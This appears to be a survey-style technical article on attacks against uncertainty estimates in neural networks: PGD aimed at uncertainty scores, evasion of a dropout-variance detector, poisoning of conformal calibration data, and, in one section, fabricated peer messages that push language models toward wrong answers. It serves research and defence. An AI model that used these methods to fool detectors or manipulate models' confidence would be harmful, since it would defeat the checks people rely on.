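# Adversarial robustness of single-pass uncertainty estimation in neural networks

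## Uncertainty from one forward pass and the attacks it faces

Uncertainty estimation attaches to each of a model's predictions an indication of how far to trust it. For a neural network that sorts images into classes, the indication can be a probability, a distance from familiar examples, or a list of the labels that remain plausible. A hospital or a car maker can then act on the confident predictions and hand the doubtful ones to a person. Single-pass methods need little computation because they run the network only once per input, with fixed weights. Their estimates may not hold when somebody alters the input on purpose, but researchers have mostly studied robustness and uncertainty separately, as *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) points out. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, often on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten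 classes, so the results may not carry over to text or sound.

### From pixels to probabilities

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so the network receives a vector $x$ of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Layer after layer transforms this vector until, just before the final layer, the network holds a vector of activations called the features. The final layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

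$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k)}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the network predicts the first class.

Methods can estimate uncertainty from several parts of a forward pass. The most obvious is the output probabilities, where one can take the largest probability as the confidence or compute the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes share it equally. Some networks output the parameters of a distribution over the probabilities themselves. Other methods use the distance between a new image's features and those of the training images, which indicates how unfamiliar the image is. Conformal prediction builds a set of plausible labels from whatever the network outputs.

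Conformal prediction is a calibration step that can be added to any model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it as a way of turning any heuristic notion of uncertainty into a rigorous one. The user picks a nonconformity score, which is high when a candidate label fits the input badly, and computes it on some fresh labelled examples (500 in their illustration). Those scores determine a cut-off, and the prediction set for a new image contains every label that scores below it. The guarantee on these sets requires exchangeability, which means roughly that swapping calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Whether the method counts as single-pass depends on the score. Computing one minus the softmax probability of the candidate label takes one forward pass,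 but Angelopoulos and Bates also list scores based on the variance across several networks, which take multiple passes.

### Ignorance and noise

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because of ignorance that study can reduce (epistemic uncertainty). *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a handwritten character that could be the digit 5 or the letter S, an ambiguity that more training data would not resolve. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a person who must judge from a mushroom's looks whether it is poisonous. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which comes from a different source than the training data, should produce high epistemic uncertainty.

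Softmax probabilities can at best express uncertainty from noise in the data. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of a bird. If the bird's features fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, most of the probability goes to "cat" instead of being split evenly, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 11 and 8 give the first class 95%, and so do logits of −8 and −11, although in the second case neither class fits. Measuring distances in feature space is an attempt to recover the information that softmax discards.

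Ledda and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all earlier attacks on uncertainty, except their own, had targeted aleatoric estimates from ordinary deterministic networks.

### Why people want a single pass

The established ways of measuring epistemic uncertainty compare several predictions for the same input. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and measures how much they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times while randomly switching off some of its units. Both approximate Bayesian averaging over the weights the training data support, and both multiply the computation. An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five forward passes per image. For dropout, *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) used 100 samples per image to estimate the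 variance.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, give real-time and resource-intensive tasks as the reason for moving to one pass. Feature-based estimates add little computation. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced the SNGP method, reports only slightly more running time than an ordinary network. It also offers a variant that needs less computation, for uses such as predicting clicks on online advertisements, where milliseconds matter.

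Even without an attacker, single-pass methods fell well short of repeated sampling in one driving-simulator test, though they did much better than plain softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues tested several methods on simulated street scenes as the sun set, and scored how well each method's uncertainty ranked images by prediction quality. On a scale where random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 100, dropout, which uses repeated sampling, scored 91.2, the single-pass method SNGP 66.7, a second single-pass method 72.5, and softmax entropy 25.9.

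Fixed weights also make the attacker's job easier because, as Ledda and colleagues note, there is only one function to fool and no random sampling to average over. In their experiments, however, an ensemble of five was the least robust technique. The largest perturbation tested reduced its variance to around $10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for a network trained with dropout, although both started at similar levels.

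### Budgets and attackers

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an input that an attacker chooses to make the model or its uncertainty estimate wrong. The attack budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change under some norm, so that $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no value in the image may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ norm instead limits the overall length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The two limits are not interchangeable, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. For example, moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 rules out that change but allows one value to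 move by about 16 times 8/255.

These norms are a crude proxy for whether a person would see the same picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the $\ell_\infty$ norm in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* but called for richer notions of perceptual similarity. The threat model does not cover an attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute gradients, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or has no access to the target and crafts the perturbation on a substitute network, hoping it transfers. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) ran both kinds of attack. For the black-box attacks they used Square Attack, a search method that improves a perturbation query by query. They kept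 the predicted label fixed in every attack, so the model's accuracy did not change and monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attacks.

An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence or detector in place. Ledda and colleagues recount a case that shows why this matters. Researchers had proposed using the variance under dropout to detect adversarial images, and on CIFAR-10 this caught 96% of attacks that made no attempt to evade it, with 1% false positives. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then built an attack that changed the label while pushing the variance below the detection threshold, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The attack needed a notably large perturbation, so the detector did make the attacker's task harder.

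### Projected gradient descent, aimed at uncertainty

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an input $x$ with label $y$, a network with weights $\theta$, and a training loss $L$ that is high when the prediction is wrong, Mądry and colleagues write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

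The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and the attacker moves each value a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back into $x+\mathcal{S}$, the set of images within the budget. For $\ell_\infty$, this means clipping every value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker then repeats both steps. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

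Nothing in this recipe requires a classification loss. Replace $L$ with the uncertainty score $U$, and PGD becomes an attack on uncertainty:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} - \gamma\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x U(x^{t})\right)$$

The attack lowers the score when $\gamma = 1$ and raises it when $\gamma = -1$. It no longer uses the label $y$, so the attacker doesn't need to know the right answer.

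How uncertainty changes during an attack depends on the attack's target. When Ledda and colleagues attacked dropout networks and ensembles to change the label, uncertainty first rose, because the image had to cross the boundary between two classes, and then fell. An attack that stops at the first wrong label leaves the image close to that boundary, where uncertainty is high. This probably explains much of why uncertainty once looked like a promising way to detect attacks. When the attack instead kept the least uncertain image found at each step, uncertainty fell steadily.

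PGD does not necessarily find the worst perturbation within its budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence concerns the classification loss, and an uncertainty score may have a rougher surface. Against DUQ, a single-pass method based on distances to class centres, Ledda and colleagues took 10 steps of 0.001 with budgets of up to 8/255, or 0.031. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attack starts at the original image, those steps can cover only 0.01, about a third of the largest budget, so a method could withstand the attack just because it had too few steps. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget, rules out a better attack.

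### What the attacker wants

Ledda and colleagues divide these attacks into two types. Overconfidence attacks lower the reported uncertainty, which damages the system's integrity because predictions that should have been checked go through unchecked. Underconfidence attacks raise the uncertainty, which damages availability. In their 2023 experiments, Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks. Obadinma and colleagues later tested both types.

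An attacker may lower a model's uncertainty to make a wrong prediction look confident or to make an OOD input look familiar. As an example of the first aim, suppose a car misreads a traffic sign with 55% confidence and would normally fall back on a cautious default. A perturbation that raises the confidence to 99% without changing the prediction prevents that fallback. For the second aim, Ledda and colleagues describe a crowd-counting tool for police that should flag frames shot in extreme light or weather. If an attacker suppresses the flag, officers may trust a count that is far too low, and people could die as a result.

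Attackers can cause false alarms by raising a model's uncertainty. In a hospital, an attacker with no medical knowledge can overload staff with unnecessary reviews by making the model uncertain about routine scans. After enough false alarms, users may ignore the system entirely.

Attackers can also mix the directions, for example by lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones, which requires knowing which answers are right. In their later paper, Ledda and colleagues reduce all such goals to the uncertainty span, which is the range between the lowest and highest uncertainty an attacker can reach for a given input within the budget. When the span is narrow, none of these attacks can change the uncertainty much.

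### How researchers keep score

The basic measure for prediction sets is coverage, the share of inputs whose set contains the true label. Average set size is also needed, because a set that lists every label always contains the true one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that a large set indicates high uncertainty. An attack can target either measure. Because coverage is an average, it can also hide uneven performance. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of sets that always contain the true label for 90% of people and never do for the remaining 10%, which gives a coverage of exactly 90%.

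Researchers usually measure OOD detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing gives 50%. When Postels and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing, softmax entropy scored 89.0% and SNGP 93.2%. An AUROC below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to get lower uncertainty scores than ordinary ones, which can realistically happen under attack.

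AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to pick one. The false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate measures performance at a single threshold. The threshold is set to catch, say, 95% of the OOD or adversarial inputs, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of ordinary inputs that are also flagged. (Some papers treat the ordinary inputs as the class to detect, which swaps the roles.) Even when this rate is low, most alarms can be false. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises about ten false alarms for every attack it catches.

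The rejection rate is the share of inputs that a system declines to decide because their uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Sournac and colleagues call the accepted share "coverage", which is different from coverage in conformal prediction. Plotting accuracy on the accepted inputs against the rejection rate shows whether the system first rejects the inputs it would misclassify. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a related dataset whose classes the network had never learned. An ideal uncertainty score would reject exactly those 900 images at a rejection rate of 60%. When the CIFAR-100 images were perturbed strongly enough, dropout and ensembles rejected the CIFAR-10 images first.

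## Conformal prediction and how a perturbed input breaks its guarantee

Conformal prediction sets have firmer mathematical backing than most single-pass uncertainty estimates, because a theorem limits how often they miss the true label. The theorem holds for any network, however inaccurate, but it requires new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration data. A perturbation too small to see can violate that requirement.

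### Building a prediction set

Split conformal prediction, the version that suits neural networks, divides the labelled data into two parts. The network trains on only one part, so its errors on the other, the calibration set, are a fair sample of its errors on new inputs. Full conformal prediction doesn't split the data, but Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) don't use it in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* because it needs far more computation for every new input.

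The user then chooses a nonconformity score. The simplest is one minus the softmax probability of the candidate label:

$$S(x,y) = 1 - p_y(x)$$

A label with probability 0.9 gets a score of 0.1. Because every image faces the same bar, this score tends to cover easy examples more often than necessary and hard ones too seldom, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) note in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. The adaptive prediction sets (APS) score is meant to correct this. It adds up the probabilities of all labels that rank above the candidate, plus a random fraction $u$ (between 0 and 1) of the candidate's own probability:

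$$S_{\mathrm{APS}}(x,y) = \sum_{j:\,p_j(x) > p_y(x)} p_j(x) + u\,p_y(x)$$

If a network gives cat 0.60, dog 0.30 and fox 0.10, and the random number $u$ is 0.5, the APS scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95. A threshold on this score admits labels in order of decreasing probability until they account for enough of the total, so an image gets a longer list when the network spreads probability over more labels.

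The threshold comes from the calibration set. Let $n$ be the number of calibration examples and $\alpha$ the share of misses that the user will tolerate. For each calibration example, the user computes the score of its true label, sorts the $n$ scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new input contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold:

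$$C(x) = \{\,y : S(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

Suppose nine calibration images have the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.70 under the one-minus-softmax rule, and the user accepts $\alpha = 0.2$. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth smallest score is 0.48, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.52 to enter the set. For the image with cat at 0.60, dog at 0.30 and fox at 0.10, the set is {cat}.

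If the user wanted 95% coverage, $k$ would be 10, but nine images give only nine scores. The threshold would then be infinite, and every prediction set would include every label.

### Why the guarantee holds

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proved that if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, then

$$\Pr\left(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof uses only the rank of the new image's true-label score among ten scores, its own and the nine calibration scores. Exchangeability makes every ordering of the ten examples equally likely, so, leaving ties aside, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The set includes the true label exactly when its score takes one of the eight lowest places, which has a probability of 8 in 10. The formula for $k$ uses $n+1$ because the new image counts as one of the ten. In the example, the cat's score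 of 0.40 lies between 0.35 and 0.48, which puts it in eighth place, the highest place the set still covers.

This argument holds regardless of the network's accuracy. A poor network gives true labels high scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets until they contain the true label often enough. The network has to be fixed before calibration, because training on the calibration images would give them lower scores than new images get.

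The guaranteed 80% is an average over calibration sets as well as new images. A user has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives may be above or below 80%. With independent examples and no ties, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 12 percentage points for nine examples and an 80% target, and about 1.3 points for 500 examples and a 90% target.

The guarantee is an average over images, however much calibration data is used, so it gives no assurance about the images an attacker picks. Users would prefer a guarantee for each image, but Gendler and colleagues point out that no method can give one from finite data without strong assumptions. APS can come closer in practice. On perturbed CIFAR-10 images, their APS sets had similar coverage in all ten classes, while coverage with the simpler score varied greatly from class to class.

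### The step that fails under attack

If an attacker perturbs the cat image so that the probabilities become 0.45 for cat, 0.53 for dog and 0.02 for fox, the scores become 0.55, 0.47 and 0.98. The threshold is still 0.48, so the set is {dog}. It contains one label, as it did before the attack, so the user can't tell from its size that anything is wrong.

The attack has moved the cat's score from eighth place to ninth. A true label still enters the set when its score is among the eight lowest, but the ten places are no longer equally likely, because the attacker has raised one score and left the other nine alone. If the calibration images had been attacked in the same way, the places would be equally likely again. This is the reasoning behind calibration on attacked data, the subject of *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

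The attacker can use ordinary PGD to raise the score $1-p_y$. PGD on a classifier usually maximizes the loss $-\log p_y$, which lowers the true label's probability $p_y$ and so raises the score. The attacker does not need to know the threshold or the calibration data.

The damage depends on how many true labels score just below the threshold. Let $G$ be the most that a permitted perturbation can raise the true-label score $S$ of a given input. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, shows that the worst-case loss of coverage is

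$$\Pr\left(\hat q - G < S \le \hat q\right)$$

This is the share of inputs whose true label is in the set but close enough to the threshold for an attacker to push it out. If $G$ were 0.15 for every image in the example, true labels scoring between 0.33 and 0.48 would drop out of the set. Bounding $G$ is therefore one way to restore a guarantee. The bound can come from a Lipschitz constant computed from the network's weights, or from averaging the score over random noise, as Gendler and colleagues do.

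### How far coverage falls on images

Gendler and colleagues presented their noise-averaging method as the first conformal method to account for such perturbations, and they also measured how ordinary sets do without it. They used residual networks, a common type of image classifier, trained on clean images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They divided the remaining images equally between calibration and testing and averaged over 50 random divisions. On clean test images, ordinary sets reached the 90% target. PGD then perturbed every test image within a small $\ell_2$ budget, with these results for the one-minus-softmax score:

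| Dataset | $\ell_2$ budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 89.94% | 26.7% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 71.03% | 12.19% | 29.24% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 75.69% | 19.59% | 38.02% |

These budgets are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.125 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by a little over half a step on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so an attacker who had to submit such a file would need to concentrate the change in fewer pixels.

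On CIFAR-10, coverage under attack was almost the same as accuracy under attack. The network classified about 90% of clean images correctly, so sets of roughly one label were enough for 90% coverage, and a one-label set misses the true label whenever the prediction is wrong. Clean accuracy was lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the sets had to be larger, and the extra labels probably included some of the true labels that the attack had stopped the network from ranking first.

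Another network in the paper, VGG-19, had coverage of only about 30% on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, even though it classified 55% of them correctly. If the top label is correct but missing from the set, its probability is below the required level, so every lower-ranked label's is too, and the set is empty. This must have happened for at least roughly a quarter of the perturbed images. An empty set at least alerts the user, unlike a set such as {dog}.

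### Missing labels and swollen sets

An attacker can also leave the true label in the prediction set but spread the probability over so many classes that the set is too large to be useful. This is an underconfidence attack, whereas changing the set from {cat} to {dog} has the effect of an overconfidence attack.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the Optimal Size Attack, which aims to enlarge prediction sets. Gradient methods cannot work directly with the number of labels in a set, because it changes in whole steps. The attack therefore replaces the count with a sum of sigmoid functions, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, and searches for a perturbation that maximizes this sum. The attacker is assumed not to know the defender's threshold, so the attack uses the true label's score as the reference point. The perturbation raises the number of labels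 that score near or above the true one, and a set that still contains the true label must also contain the labels that score above it.

With the one-minus-softmax score, the threshold limits how many labels a set can contain. Probabilities sum to one, so if a label needs a probability of at least $p$ to be included, a set can have at most $1/p$ labels. In the cat example $p$ is 0.52, so an attacker can empty the set or replace its only label but cannot add a second. If the network often gave the correct label a low probability on the calibration images, $p$ is much lower. At $p = 0.02$, a set can contain up to 50 labels.

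*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) calls prediction sets "coverage reliable" if an adversary cannot remove labels from them and "size reliable" if an adversary cannot add any. The attack on the cat image removed one label and added another.

### Poisoning the calibration data

An attacker who cannot change the test images may be able to tamper with the data the defender collected earlier, which is called poisoning. Poisoning the training data can make the network worse, but conformal prediction would still reach its target coverage if the calibration data were clean, because the coverage theorem holds for bad networks too. The prediction sets would probably be larger. Poisoning the calibration data breaks the guarantee because it moves the threshold.

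In the example, the calibration image with a score of 0.70 has a probability of 0.30 on its true label. If the network gives the other 0.70 to a wrong label and an attacker replaces the true label with that wrong one, the image's score drops to 0.30. The threshold, which is the eighth smallest score, then falls from 0.48 to 0.35, and the unperturbed cat image, with its score of 0.40, gets an empty set. Average coverage falls from 80% to 70%, because the threshold is now the seventh smallest of the original scores.

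The attacker can instead enlarge the prediction sets by mislabeling an image that the network classifies well. If this raises the image's score from 0.05 to 0.95, the threshold rises to 0.70, and the cat image gets the set {cat, dog}.

Zargarbashi and colleagues found that, with a 90% target on CIFAR-10, coverage fell from 89.7% to 87.2% with one poisoned calibration label and to 85.9% with two. Each poisoned label moves the threshold by at most one rank, so the effect is smaller with a larger calibration set.

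Zargarbashi and colleagues defend against false calibration labels by assuming that there are up to a given number of them and computing the most lenient threshold consistent with that assumption. In the example, allowing for one false label moves the poisoned threshold from 0.35 back to 0.48. On CIFAR-10, the same allowance restored coverage to 90.0%, while the average prediction set on clean data grew from 1.41 to 1.58 labels. They also tested perturbed calibration images with correct labels. Coverage fell slightly when the attacker could alter only a few images and substantially when the attacker could alter them all.

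In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed black-box attacks that change the uncertainty of examples chosen in advance. They report that these attacks manipulate uncertainty better than conventional poisoning, which is meant to cause misclassifications, and that existing defences against conventional poisoning do not stop them.

Poisoning is a particular concern when several organisations calibrate a model together, since any of them may submit false information. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on coverage when some participants are malicious and proposes a way to estimate how many there are.

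### Network traffic with fields the attacker controls

Norm budgets fit photographs only crudely, and they fit other kinds of data even less well. Li studied intrusion detection, in which a model assigns the record of a network connection to a class such as denial of service. An attacker controls some fields of the record, including the number of packets sent and the duration of the connection, but not those that depend on the machine at the other end.

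Li fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, an open language model, on three public datasets and calibrated it on clean traffic for 95% coverage. The main experiment changed every controllable field by a random amount, up to 0.15 or 0.30 in normalised units. A program then made the record consistent again, for example by recomputing a rate from the new count and duration. Coverage fell to 85% at the smaller setting and 84% at the larger on HIKARI-2021, to 39% and 36% on CIC-IDS-2018, and to 9% and 8% on RT-IoT2022. Picking one of five candidate labels at random would give 20%. Because the changes were random rather than chosen to do harm, this is more a stress test than an attack.

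Li also simulated an adversary who tries 20 changes per record, queries the model's score for the true label each time and keeps the most damaging change. On RT-IoT2022, coverage fell from near the target to between 0% and 0.6% with three language models. This adversary knows the true label and can query the target model freely, which is more than most real attackers could do.

The limit of 0.15 applies only to the initial change in the controllable fields, so it is not a norm budget in the usual sense. Recomputed fields can change by more than the limit, and fields outside the attacker's influence do not change. A change within the limit can still be noticeable, and it may be impossible to send real packets that produce the altered record.

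Weighted conformal prediction is a standard correction for test data that differ from the calibration data. It gives a calibration example more weight if similar examples are more common in the test data. On HIKARI-2021 it raised coverage to about 90%, still short of the target, and on CIC-IDS-2018 it did not help. On RT-IoT2022 coverage averaged about 51%, but the three runs at the larger setting gave 16%, 73% and 64%. Li's explanation is that clean and perturbed traffic hardly overlap, so nearly all the weight falls on a few calibration examples.

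Removing every field that the attacker could change, directly or through a recomputed value, worked much better. In all 180 attack attempts on RT-IoT2022, the model's input stayed the same, so $G$ was zero and coverage did not change. But accuracy on clean traffic fell from over 99% to between 86% and 92%, depending on the language model. Li found the fields to remove by trial perturbations, which could miss a dependency. This defense has no equivalent for image classifiers under a norm budget, because the attacker can change every pixel.

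### Language models under peer pressure

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) broke the guarantee without changing the question at all. They calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, using one minus the probability of the correct answer as the score. They then showed each model the same questions followed by six short, made-up messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The target was 90% coverage:

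| Model | Average fall in the correct answer's probability | Coverage with the model's own threshold | Coverage with one shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.747 | 61% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 72% | 99.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.226 | 74% | 68.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.151 | 90% | 90.6% |

With the shared threshold, coverage across the four models averaged 73.9%, but Llama's 99.3% is an artefact of that threshold, which kept any answer with a probability of at least 0.0004. Llama rarely gives the correct answer a lower probability. With its own threshold of about 0.013, Llama's coverage fell to 72%. Mistral's figure is less certain, because its coverage was 81% in runs where one of the six speakers had a title such as "lab supervisor".

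A model's confidence when alone did not predict how well it resisted. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma started with nearly the same average confidence, yet Qwen's fell about five times as far. The larger Qwen2.5-32B dropped to 63%, so size did not protect it either. These are all open models from 2024, and results may differ for newer ones.

Setting a stricter coverage target reduced the loss of coverage under pressure. With a 95% target and a separate threshold for each model, Hu and Su measured coverage under pressure of about 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Mistral. At a 99% target, coverage no longer collapsed, but the threshold was so loose that the prediction sets excluded almost nothing.

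An attacker can also make the damage harder to see in average coverage by targeting only some of the questions. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to make one predictor, then attacked only the 10% of questions with the lowest reported confidence. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. An attacker could choose these questions without knowing the right answers. But the messages in the experiment always named a wrong answer, and an attacker without the answer key would sometimes name the right one by accident, which tends to improve coverage.

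Some systems act on their own when the prediction set contains a single answer and otherwise ask a person. Hu and Su found that when the messages changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer in 12.1% of cases, so such a system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B the figure was 71.4%. With APS it was zero, but only because its sets listed nearly all four options on almost every question.

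This attacker has no norm budget, because there is no agreed way to measure the size of a conversation. The attacker must control the messages the model reads from its peers, but does not need the model's weights or the calibration data. Hu and Su used fabricated transcripts and did not attack a deployed system.

They call the input unchanged because they count only the question, although the text the model processes does change. Weighted conformal prediction fails under either definition. If the input is the question alone, clean and attacked inputs are identical and every weight equals one. If it includes the messages, the attacker can rewrite them after the defender has estimated the weights. Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The defender would also have to know in advance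 which questions the attacker would target.

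## Feature-distance detectors and the attacks that shrink the distance

The prediction sets described so far used scores based on softmax probabilities, which can be high even for an image unlike anything in the training data. Feature-distance detectors instead measure how far an image's features lie from the features of the training images. They detect untampered OOD images well, and several of them work on an already trained classifier without retraining. But an attacker who can compute gradients through the network can alter an image so that its features lie at a normal distance from those of the training images.

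### Distance to the class means

The standard example comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They run a trained network over its training images and compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$. They also compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which describes how widely the features scatter around their class mean in each direction. For a new image with features $z$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean is

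$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts distance in units of standard deviations. Suppose there is one class with two uncorrelated features, mean (0, 0), and variances of 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The feature vector (2, 0) lies at distance 1 and (0, 2) at distance 4, although both are at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. A detector with a threshold of 3 flags (0, 2) and lets (2, 0) pass. It also lets (0, 1.4) pass, at distance 2.8.

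Lee and colleagues justified the formula by noting that if each class's features follow a Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities given the features have exactly the form of a softmax. They reasoned that a softmax classifier's features might therefore be Gaussian. But a softmax output does not imply Gaussian features, and Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the shared covariance an unreasonable assumption.

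Kamoi and Kobayashi then looked for another reason the method works. They took the 512 features of a CIFAR-10 network and sorted the directions in feature space by how much the training data vary along them. A classifier using only the nine directions with the most variance reached 94.1% accuracy, as good as with all 512. A classifier using the other 503 reached 20.5%, where guessing gives 10%. But a Mahalanobis distance computed from those 503 directions alone had an AUROC of 93.94% at telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, compared with 93.92% for the original method. So the detector relies mostly on directions that the classifier hardly needs, where training images barely vary and OOD images differ from them. In the two-feature example, this is the direction with variance 0.25.

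Lee and colleagues refined this method by computing a distance at several layers of the network and combining the distances in a weighted sum. They also added a pre-processing step that changes every incoming image slightly to reduce its distance, which helps because ordinary images and OOD images respond differently. With a threshold that let 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass, the largest softmax probability flagged 32.5% of SVHN images, the plain distance flagged 54.5%, and the version with both refinements flagged 96.4%.

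The 96.4% figure depends on having some SVHN images in advance, because Lee and colleagues used them to choose the layer weights and the size of the nudge. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, detection fell to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the same change lowered detection from 91.9% to 41.9%.

### Neighbours, densities and kernels

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the training images and scores a new image by the distance from its features to the $k$-th nearest stored features. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. With $k$ above 1, a single odd training image cannot make a strange input look familiar. Some versions use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the feature vectors and ignores their lengths.

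DDU, the method that Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, propose, fits a Gaussian to each class and adds them up into a density:

$$q(z) = \sum_c q(z \mid c)\, q(c)$$

Here $q(c)$ is the share of training images in class $c$, and $q(z \mid c)$ is a Gaussian with that class's own mean and covariance. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty. For a single class, the density falls as the Mahalanobis distance grows, so the two scores are closely related. Giving each class its own covariance improved detection in all the paper's comparisons except those with SVHN. DDU also requires a network trained with spectral normalisation, and it uses the entropy of the softmax to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

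DUQ replaces the softmax layer during training. It learns a centroid $e_c$ and a matrix $W_c$ for each class, and scores the class by a kernel that decays with distance:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c z - e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The network predicts the class with the highest kernel value, and the lower that value is, the higher the uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that this score doesn't distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. If two centroids lie six units apart and $\sigma$ is 1, an image halfway between them gets a kernel value of 0.01 for each class. An image three units from one centroid in some unrelated direction gets the same highest value.

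SNGP and DUE use a Gaussian process as the output layer. A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new point and the training points, and gives each prediction a variance. With a single noise-free training point and a similarity of $\exp(-r^2/2)$ at distance $r$, the variance is $1-\exp(-r^2)$, which is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The exact calculation takes too much computation for large training sets, so both methods approximate it.

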